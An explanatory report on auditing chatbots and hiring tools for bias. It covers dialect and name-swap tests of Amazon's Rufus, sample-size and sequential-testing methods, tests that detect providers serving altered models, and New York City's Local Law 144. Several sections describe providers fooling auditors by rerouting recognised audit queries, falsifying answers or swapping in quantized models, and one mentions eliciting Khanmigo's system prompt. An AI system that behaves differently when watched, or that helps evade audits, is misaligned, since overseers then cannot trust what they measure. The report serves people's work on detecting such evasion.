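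They propose a procedure that needs only black-box access. The auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends them all, and compares the quality of the answers. They recommend asking native speakers to do the rewriting or, failing that, using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They warn against rewriting the questions with a language model, which tends to exaggerate dialects.

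Harvey and colleagues explain each step with an imagined audit of Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the education non-profit Khan Academy. Khanmigo has no public API, so an auditor would have to type every question by hand or build a copy. A copy needs the same underlying model, which Khan Academy has named, and the same system prompt. When the team asked Khanmigo for its system prompt in October 2024, it produced a plausible one. Khanmigo also uses a calculator, which the copy would lack, so the auditor would have to ignore the copy's arithmetic errors.

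The auditor could take questions from Khan Academy's suggestions for students and rewrite them in dialects common in American schools and with typical spelling mistakes. The auditor would then have to decide what counts as a good answer. Refusing to answer a question is a failure for a customer-service chatbot but may be appropriate for a tutor when a student asks for the solution.

One audit tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers turned example questions published by Amazon into 720 prompts in six varieties of English, with and without typing errors, and entered them by hand in Amazon's app. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same prompts in standard English.

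Rufus was especially error-prone when questions left out "is", as some dialects, including African American English, allow. When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong 6 percent of the time (6 of 108). When it didn't, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong 69 percent of the time (25 of 36), usually because it searched for other products instead of answering. The prompts were rewordings of a much smaller number of questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also identifies a specific problem Amazon could fix, which an overall score would not.

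Comparisons between dialects are less reliable. Multi-VALUE had 76 features for Appalachian English but 32 for Chicano English, and many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals. Rufus may have done well on these prompts because they contained little dialect.

The team also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt found online. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90 percent of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. This is encouraging, but two chatbots that seldom do either would often match anyway. The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so testing it could not have revealed the jacket problem.

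Providers have since replaced most of the hosted models in these studies, so the percentages apply to older versions. In 2026, auditors found gaps between accents in OpenAI's and Google's voice models, which suggests that newer systems can still serve people differently because of how they express themselves.

### A name is not a race

A name can also suggest age, religion or social class. If a model gives worse career advice to Lakisha than to Molly, it may be responding to what it has learned about the incomes of people with those names. Using many names averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't solve this problem if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower income.

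One reply is that a user called Lakisha gets the worse advice whether the model associated her name with race or with class. This is a good answer if the auditor claims only that people with certain names get worse results, but it does not support a claim about Black users in general, many of whom have names that models do not associate with any race.

The size of the effect also depends on how often the model has access to the user's name. If the model had access to the name in 15 percent of chats, and the name lowered the quality of replies in 2 percent of those, it would affect 0.3 percent of all chats.

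Names have still been useful for finding discrimination by people. Eloundou and colleagues describe a well-known study of job applications in which applicants with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. The same caution applied to that study, but few people concluded that the difference was harmless.

Harvey and colleagues point out that a program that generates dialect has no identity, so their results are evidence of bias against text in African American English, not against Black Americans. To show bias against Black Americans, an auditor would need to know how Black customers actually write to Rufus.

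### Invented requests and real use

Many controlled tests involve decisions that ordinary users never ask a chatbot to make, such as whether to approve a stranger's loan. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 such prompts with 18,900 real chats and had software sort them into two clusters by content. The clusters separated the prompts from the chats almost perfectly (99.7 percent), so a bias in one kind of request may not appear in the other.

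Auditors can partly answer this objection by replaying real requests or by using questions that the provider recommends. Replaying everyone's requests under both names averages the effect over all users' requests, and that mix may not match what either group asks. Suppose female names increase stereotyping by 2 percentage points in stories and have no effect elsewhere. If stories make up 2 percent of all requests but 10 percent of women's, the test will show an increase of 0.04 points, while the increase for women's own requests is 0.2 points.

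An audit's results can also depend on the settings used. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommended for police work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default of 80 percent, which customers were likely to use. Chatbot auditors should likewise test the product with the settings most people have, even if the provider recommends others.

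These tests also cover only one moment in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The others stopped at the invitation to interview, missing substantial discrimination that came later. Most chatbot tests stop after one reply. If a model is slightly less helpful to one group at every turn, the difference could be much larger after ten turns than after one.

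### What control removes and what it hides

In a controlled test, the auditor sends every request, so the results cannot be confounded by differences between real users, such as their topics or subscriptions, or by differences between them that nobody has thought of. The auditor therefore does not need to estimate how strong a hidden difference between users would have to be to explain the results. The results could still be misleading if the cue carries extra information or if the service is running experiments on different accounts.

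But people are also harmed through some of those differences, and holding them fixed hides that harm. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method. People in different groups write differently and about different topics, and the resulting biases are "not detectable" by swapping names.

A name swap could have missed a large disparity in Rufus. If an auditor had asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" as Ashley and as Lakisha, Rufus would probably have answered both correctly. The auditor would have reported no disparity, even though customers who left out "is" were getting wrong answers most of the time. The dialect test found the problem only because the team varied the grammar, and an auditor has to suspect that a feature matters before testing it.

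Topics are even harder to test, because changing the topic also changes the request. If a model gives poor advice about sickle-cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, it will give the same poor advice whatever name the prompt uses, so comparing names won't reveal the problem. Similarly, matched riders at a single corner can't discover that a whole district has too few cars.

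For such harms, an auditor needs records of conversations to see what each group asks. The two methods are more informative together. If the records show a gap between groups but swapping names on the same requests produces none, the auditor can set aside the names and look for the cause in the topics, the writing or the account settings.

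## How many queries an audit needs, and whether the answers can be trusted

An auditor needs enough replies to tell a real gap between groups from chance variation. The number of replies needed depends mainly on the size of the gap, and the auditor can estimate that number before sending any queries.

### Requests per group

Suppose the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the model refuses, and the true rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂. If the auditor sends n requests for each group, the typical error in the measured gap (its standard error) is:

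standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

By the usual 5 percent threshold, the auditor reports a gap only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance one time in 20 when the groups don't differ. The auditor also wants a good chance of catching a gap that does exist. This chance is the power of the test, and the conventional target is 80 percent. To reach it, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives:

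n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a model refuses 10 percent of one group's requests and 12 percent of the other's, the audit needs 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.02², or about 3,800, queries per group.

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
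| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. Rare outcomes also require many requests, even when one group's rate is twice the other's. Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1 percent of the cases OpenAI tested, and an outside auditor would need about 47,000 requests in total to detect a doubling of that rate. A program can send that many through an API, but typing them into an app is impractical. Researchers testing Amazon's Rufus entered 720 prompts by hand, or 120 for each variety of English if they split them evenly. With 120 requests per group and a rate of 10 percent in one group, an auditor can reliably detect a higher rate in another group only if it is at least about 23 percent.

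An audit with controlled prompts can need far fewer requests, because both versions in a pair contain the same question and usually get the same outcome. The gap comes only from pairs with different outcomes. If the model refuses only the first version in 1 percent of pairs and only the second in 3 percent, the gap is still 2 percentage points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it.

The formula assumes that every request is an independent draw. Sending 38 prompts 100 times each yields 3,800 replies, but they provide evidence about only those 38 prompts. The formula also assumes a single comparison. An auditor who makes ten comparisons can keep the chance of any false alarm to no more than 5 percent by using a 0.5 percent threshold for each. That replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and raises the required sample size from 3,800 to about 6,500.

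A small audit that finds no gap is weak evidence that there isn't one. With 500 requests per group, an auditor would miss a difference between outcome rates of 10 and 12 percent more than four times out of five. Cen and Alur compare a test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the starting assumption is that the system complies, the auditor has the burden of proof, and a company that supplies little data is more likely to pass. If the company must instead show that the gap is below some tolerance, it has a reason to supply more data.

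### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Fixing the number of requests in advance wastes requests when the gap is large. An auditor who has seen 60 refusals in 100 requests from one group and 5 in 100 from the other has little reason to send thousands more. But stopping as soon as an ordinary test becomes significant produces too many false alarms. An auditor who tests after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19 percent chance of finding a "significant" gap where none exists.

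Sequential tests use stopping rules designed for repeated checks. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, let the auditor choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and recalculate one number after each answer:

Λ = log(L_beyond / L_within)

L_within is the probability of the answers so far under the best-fitting pair of group rates that differ by no more than the tolerance. L_beyond is the same probability under the best-fitting pair that differ by more. If Λ reaches 2.77, the answers are 16 times as probable under a violation, and the auditor stops and reports a violation. If Λ falls to −1.56, the answers are nearly five times as probable under compliance, and the auditor stops and passes the model. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test records run out, the result is inconclusive.

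Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on small neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared men and women in two datasets, a 2018 survey of Californians and an older census extract called Adult. One measure was how often the model predicted a high income. The other was how often it did so for people who really had one. The table shows the results of 20 runs for each model, with a 5-point tolerance:

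| Data and people compared | True gap | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adult, everyone | 17.1 | 215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| California, everyone | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| California, everyone | 8.9 | 2,412 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| California, high earners | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| California, high earners | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
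| Adult, high earners | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Adult, high earners | 8.2 | 2,492 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

When the gap was far above the tolerance, about 200 queries could replace 4,000. When it was only two or three points above, most runs ended without an answer. An auditor who always used the full budget was right at least 95 percent of the time, but this comparison is a little unfair to the sequential method. For high earners in the Adult dataset, the full budget covered all 3,362 available records. The true gap was calculated from those same records, so that auditor could not have been wrong.

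The stopping values come from a simpler kind of test, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that the values guarantee particular error rates. They found that using the model's raw scores instead of only its yes-or-no predictions cut the average for one of the California models from 2,349 queries to 708. But a gap in scores is different from a gap in decisions, and among high earners the raw-score audits were mostly inconclusive.

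### Requests that real users don't send

Sending more queries doesn't help if they come from the wrong population. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues audited a model built for Californians using data on people from other states, the average error was more than 12 points. By comparison, 3,800 requests per group are enough to detect a 2-point gap. With data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, the auditor would have wrongly failed the model under a common benchmark that allows a gap of up to 20 points.

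The error can provably be as large as the mismatch between the auditor's sample and the real users. Suppose a model approves half the men and half the women who apply in English, but every man and no woman who applies in French. If all its real users write in English, the true gap in approval rates is zero. An auditor who sends a tenth of the test applications in French will measure approval rates of 55 percent for men and 45 percent for women, a gap of 10 points. Conversely, if some real users wrote in French, an auditor who tested only in English would miss the discrimination against the women among them.

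As a remedy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run the model on its own users' data and give the auditor a disguised copy of the results. It can either generate artificial records with the same statistical patterns or change some of the real entries at random. In the random method, the chance of keeping an entry with k possible values is:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. For a yes-or-no entry, an ε of 1 keeps the true value 73 percent of the time. Because the auditor knows this rate, they can correct the averages without learning any one person's true answer. In the experiments, the method estimated fairness well when ε was 10, but less well with stronger privacy. At an ε of 10, only about one in 22,000 yes-or-no entries is changed, so this setting gives very little privacy.

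The scheme solves the sampling problem by making the auditor depend on the company, which chooses the records and runs the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that it does both honestly. Sabato and Yom-Tov's method, in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-level Statistics*, needs even less data. It uses only each group's overall rates to calculate the smallest combined amount of unfairness and error that a classifier could have. An auditor could apply this to published totals without querying the model, though the totals would also have to be accurate.

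### More queries or deeper access

Auditors often ask companies for more access to a model, and companies often refuse. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments on how much that access helps compared with more queries or computing power.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, including group membership. The auditor was another neural network, which received between 4 and 100 queries with a classifier's responses and estimated its fairness gap. The researchers varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor network (their measure of computing power) and the level of access. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score and then the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

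More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

This reasoning should apply to larger models too, at least for the comparison between queries and access. The result for computing power is more doubtful, because subtracting one average from another takes very little computation. With 100 queries, the auditor network had to learn to do something similar from 5,450 input numbers, and some of the smaller networks had only one or two neurons per layer. Part of the benefit of computing power therefore comes from how the team built the auditor.

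The second experiment tested whether an auditor could identify falsified answers. The team trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who, when asked about one person, returned the model's response to a similar person for whom the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0.5.

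An auditor that saw only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. A "yes" is a believable answer to almost any input, so it doesn't by itself show where it came from. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input by 0.05. This adds up to about 0.69 with full access, which is still far from reliable.

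Both experiments used small synthetic classifiers with one-word answers. A chatbot's reply is much longer, and a user would notice if it answered someone else's question. A dishonest provider would more likely send the auditor's question to a fairer model, and the experiment did not test that method.

In a third experiment, the team tried to detect lies told by four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Here the text alone was informative, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, and access to one hidden layer added 0.13 on average. But even with full access and the most data, an auditor trained on one kind of lie averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, compared with 0.99 on the kind it was trained on. The models themselves made these false statements, so the results provide little evidence about detecting tampering by a provider.

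### Which model answered

Even an honest provider may change its model during an audit. Suppose an auditor tests one group's prompts in the first week and the other's in the second, and an update between them cuts refusals from 12 percent to 10 for both groups. The auditor will find a 2-point gap between the groups, although the model treated them the same in each week. Alternating between the groups prevents this, but the result then averages two versions of the model, only one of which is still in use.

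A company can also serve an altered model under the original name. To save money, for example, it may store the weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such changes from the outputs alone. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference, then compares the two collections of answers. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the collections is:

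distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both collections come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If two answers match at 30 positions on average within the reference, 40 within the service and 25 between the two, the distance is 30 + 40 − (2 × 25) = 20. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two collections and counts how often the distance is at least as large.

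In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77 percent. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's versions failed every test, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. (Liang disclosed being a co-founder of Together AI.) On one task, the answers from Perplexity's smallest Llama 3 differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

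These results are too old to describe the companies' current services, but they show that a model's name can be an unreliable guide to what users receive. They don't show that the altered models were worse or treated any group unfairly. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer from the service for each prompt. The auditor also generates about 100 answers to that prompt from a trusted copy of the model. Each answer gets a score for how unlikely its words are according to the trusted copy, and the service's answer gets a rank among the others:

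r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / number of reference answers

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 40 of the 100 reference answers and ties with none, r is 0.40. When the service is running the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be evenly spread. A quantized model that chooses slightly less likely words will produce too many ranks near 1, which a standard statistical test can detect.

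The test was very good at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, but less good at detecting quantization. Zhu and colleagues averaged its power over every share of requests that a provider might divert to the altered model, from none to all. For models stored at 4 bits per weight, average power was between 39 and 64 percent on ordinary chat requests. For two of the three models stored at 8 bits, it was about 5 percent, no better than the false alarm rate.

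The two methods were also compared on commercial services. One service, run by Hugging Face, left out the space at the beginning of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so the character-matching test flagged the service every time. Restoring the space lowered that rate to 21 percent. The rank-based test had flagged the service only 19 percent of the time even before the space was restored. An auditor who relied on character matching alone could have accused the company of swapping the model because of a missing space.

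Both tests compare the service with a reference, and what an auditor can learn depends on that reference. The rank-based test requires a trusted copy of the model that the auditor can run, so it works only for models with published weights. The character-matching test can use either published weights or the same service's earlier answers. If the weights are secret, the auditor has only the earlier answers and can use them to detect that the service has changed, but not to tell whether it ever ran the model its provider described.

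To check whether a hosted model changed during an audit, the auditor could send 25 fixed prompts ten times each at the start and again at the end. If the two sets of answers differ, the audit probably covered more than one version of the model, but this test may miss a small change.

### Special treatment for auditors

A provider that recognises an auditor can give them better answers than it gives ordinary users. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to reduce this risk. It uses each prompt once, and the prompts can be ordinary questions from real users. Other methods send the same prompts repeatedly or use unusual ones, which a provider could notice and route to the original model. Zhu and colleagues don't report catching any company doing this, and they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

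Even partial rerouting can greatly increase the number of requests an audit needs. Suppose a model has a 10-point gap between two groups, and the provider recognises 80 percent of the auditor's requests and answers those fairly. The auditor will measure a gap of 2 points. Detecting that gap will take roughly 25 times as many requests, because the number needed varies inversely with the square of the gap.

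A black-box audit shows how an AI system behaves in practice only if the auditor reaches the same system as everyone else. Cen and Alur count resistance to manipulation as an advantage of auditing software, because hiring managers can change their behaviour when they know that someone is watching, whereas an AI system, they write, will behave in a black-box audit as it would in practice. They later list ensuring that the auditor reaches the same system as an unsolved problem.

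Auditors can reduce the risk of special treatment by using ordinary accounts, mixing test prompts with everyday ones and not publishing the prompts in advance. They can also send the same questions from a declared audit account and from volunteers' accounts, and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same model. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove special treatment, because the service might be running a random experiment on some accounts.

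Because a provider could manipulate the answers it gives an auditor, a finding of no disparity is less trustworthy than a finding of one. The provider has an obvious motive to hide a disparity and no motive to invent one. If an audit through a company's official research programme finds a large gap, special treatment of the auditor's queries is unlikely to explain it.

### Whether black-box access is enough

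Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an audit, while Casper and colleagues call it insufficient, which sounds like a direct disagreement.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures they didn't think to look for. Developers who know the tests can also fix the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

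Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses requests more often when they are written in a dialect, the cause could be the model or a filter that screens messages before they reach the model. The user is refused either way, but the provider would need to fix a different part in each case.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can try many prompts and find no sign of this, but the model might still do it on an untested prompt. With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor can test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from them. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't respond to the user's politics. It still isn't proof, since a better classifier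 might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should have the weights and also "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or run their analyses through a restricted interface that doesn't let them copy the model.

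Cen and Alur compare black-box access mainly with alternatives a company might offer, such as the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights. None of these determines how the finished model behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who finds few Black speakers in the data has reason to suspect a problem but no proof. A bad transcript from the finished system is direct evidence about that system, which is why Cen and Alur consider black-box evidence the easiest to attribute to the product under audit. They add that black-box access exposes fewer secrets and that auditors can reuse the same test when a company changes its model's design.

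The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can establish that a problem exists, and the fuller access they recommend includes the ability to send queries. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, because it can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They also cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access for working out how to fix faults. Both positions therefore imply that a company's documents alone are not enough for an audit, and that auditors need more than a model's outputs to explain why a disparity arose.

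Cen and Alur think that auditors often don't need full access to the way a company built its model, and would decide case by case what extra evidence a particular test requires. Casper and colleagues instead think that access should increase with the level of scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

For measuring a disparity in outcomes, Cen and Alur have the stronger argument, provided that the answers are genuine and the requests resemble those of real users. The first experiment by Goyal and colleagues supports them, though Cen is an author of both papers. The second experiment supports Casper and colleagues, because an auditor who saw only predictions could not tell which ones the developer had falsified. Gao and colleagues' results also weaken the argument that evidence from a black-box audit is easy to attribute. It is easy to attribute to whatever answered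 the auditor's requests, but in 2024 that was detectably different from the published model in 11 of 31 cases.

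## Outcome comparisons in law and regulation

An outside auditor usually has to collect outcomes one request at a time. A law can instead make the organisations that use an AI system publish their outcomes by group. New York City has enforced such a law since July 2023, for software that screens job applicants.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

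The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The city's final rule limits this to software whose output the employer relies on alone, weights more than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors doesn't need an audit. An employer that uses software to search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply doesn't need one either, because the hiring rules cover only people who have applied for a specific job.

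A hosted chatbot can fall under the law if an employer uses it to rank applicants and mostly follows the ranking. The employer, not the company that built the model, is then responsible for the audit.

For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

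The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. If a tool advances 30 percent of white applicants, the highest rate for any group, and 20 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 20/30, or 0.67. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 fails the rule, and the tool would have to advance at least 24 percent of Black applicants to pass. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish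 a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio alone does not account for chance. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap between 30 and 20 percent is not statistically significant, but with 1,000 in each, it is very unlikely to be chance. In the city's own worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does. Omitting it avoids some false alarms but can leave the smallest groups without one.

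The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any other data. The city doesn't define statistical significance or set standards for test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from.

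### What a published ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't adjust for applicants' experience or qualifications, so differences between groups in these may explain part or all of a low ratio. The ratio also leaves out people who decided not to apply and any discrimination at the interview. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

The published ratio for a scoring tool may not reflect how employers use the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

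Pooling can also hide disparities. If a tool selects 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women at one employer, and the reverse at another, each employer has a ratio of 0.67. If both employers have the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses.

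Missing information on race and sex is a bigger problem, because the calculation leaves out people who didn't state theirs. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the people with missing data belonged to one group. If x people are missing, that group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

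Suppose a tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group's rate was 50 percent. The published ratio would be 0.90. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30 to 63 percent, and its ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

### Compliance and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

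At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and some of the groups are tiny, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. But 83 percent of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 percent under the assumption that those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

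Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the team couldn't identify the type in the rest. Some of the test data was useless as evidence about hiring. In one audit, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios didn't reflect how the tool scores people.

Employers decide for themselves whether a tool carries enough weight to be covered by the law, and outsiders can't check, so the small number of published audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking it. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. According to Gerchick and colleagues, that study found 13 separate audit reports, in which 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the published ratios could be better than those of hiring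 tools in general.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

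*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt), published by a firm that sells these audits, reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has since begun proactive investigations and issued its first fines, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), which doesn't name any company that paid one. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

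The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe as much as $149,000, a small sum for a large company.

### How a disparity shifts the burden

A bad impact ratio can also support a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule produces worse outcomes for one group. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines the three steps of such a claim under US employment law. The claimant first shows a significant statistical disparity and identifies the practice that caused it. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

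Suppose an employer uses a hosted model to rank applicants, and 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants advance based on the ranking. The employer might justify the difference by showing that people with high rankings do better at the job. The claimant could reply that the model predicts performance equally well when it ignores employment gaps, and that the selection rates are then 28 and 25 percent.

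The claimant has to show that the ranking, not the later interviews, produced the gap. Comparing the groups just before and just after the ranking can show this. But the claimant doesn't have to explain what the model responded to in the résumés. That question passes to the employer, who is better able to examine the tool and its records.

For the same reason, the employer can't defend the ranking merely by pointing out that the groups' résumés differ. Duke Power lost even though its diploma rule applied to everyone, because the rule was unrelated to doing the job. An outcome comparison can therefore start a legal claim even when the gap has several possible explanations.

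### The US federal position in 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office argued that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and so pressure them to make decisions based on race. The office would change all three steps of the disparate impact test. Claimants would have to show that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice was rational or helpful for a valid purpose. Any alternative practice would have to serve that purpose equally well.

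Under this approach, the claimant would have to answer rival explanations for a gap before the employer had to justify anything. For example, the employer could argue that unequal schooling caused the difference between 30 and 20 percent.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, two law professors, argue that it misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Mills reports that in September, 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance saying that disparate-impact claims remain valid under state and federal law.

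The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would not change New York City's impact ratio, because the city's own rules contain the formula.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination. The claimants sued in federal court in California in February 2023, alleging that Workday's AI screening disadvantages applicants because of their race, age or disability. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims. According to Mills, the judge also held that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to jobs in other states if the alleged conduct originated in Workday's California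 operations.

Mills treats the ruling as confirming that employers can't avoid liability by outsourcing their screening. But refusing to dismiss the claims only lets them proceed and doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

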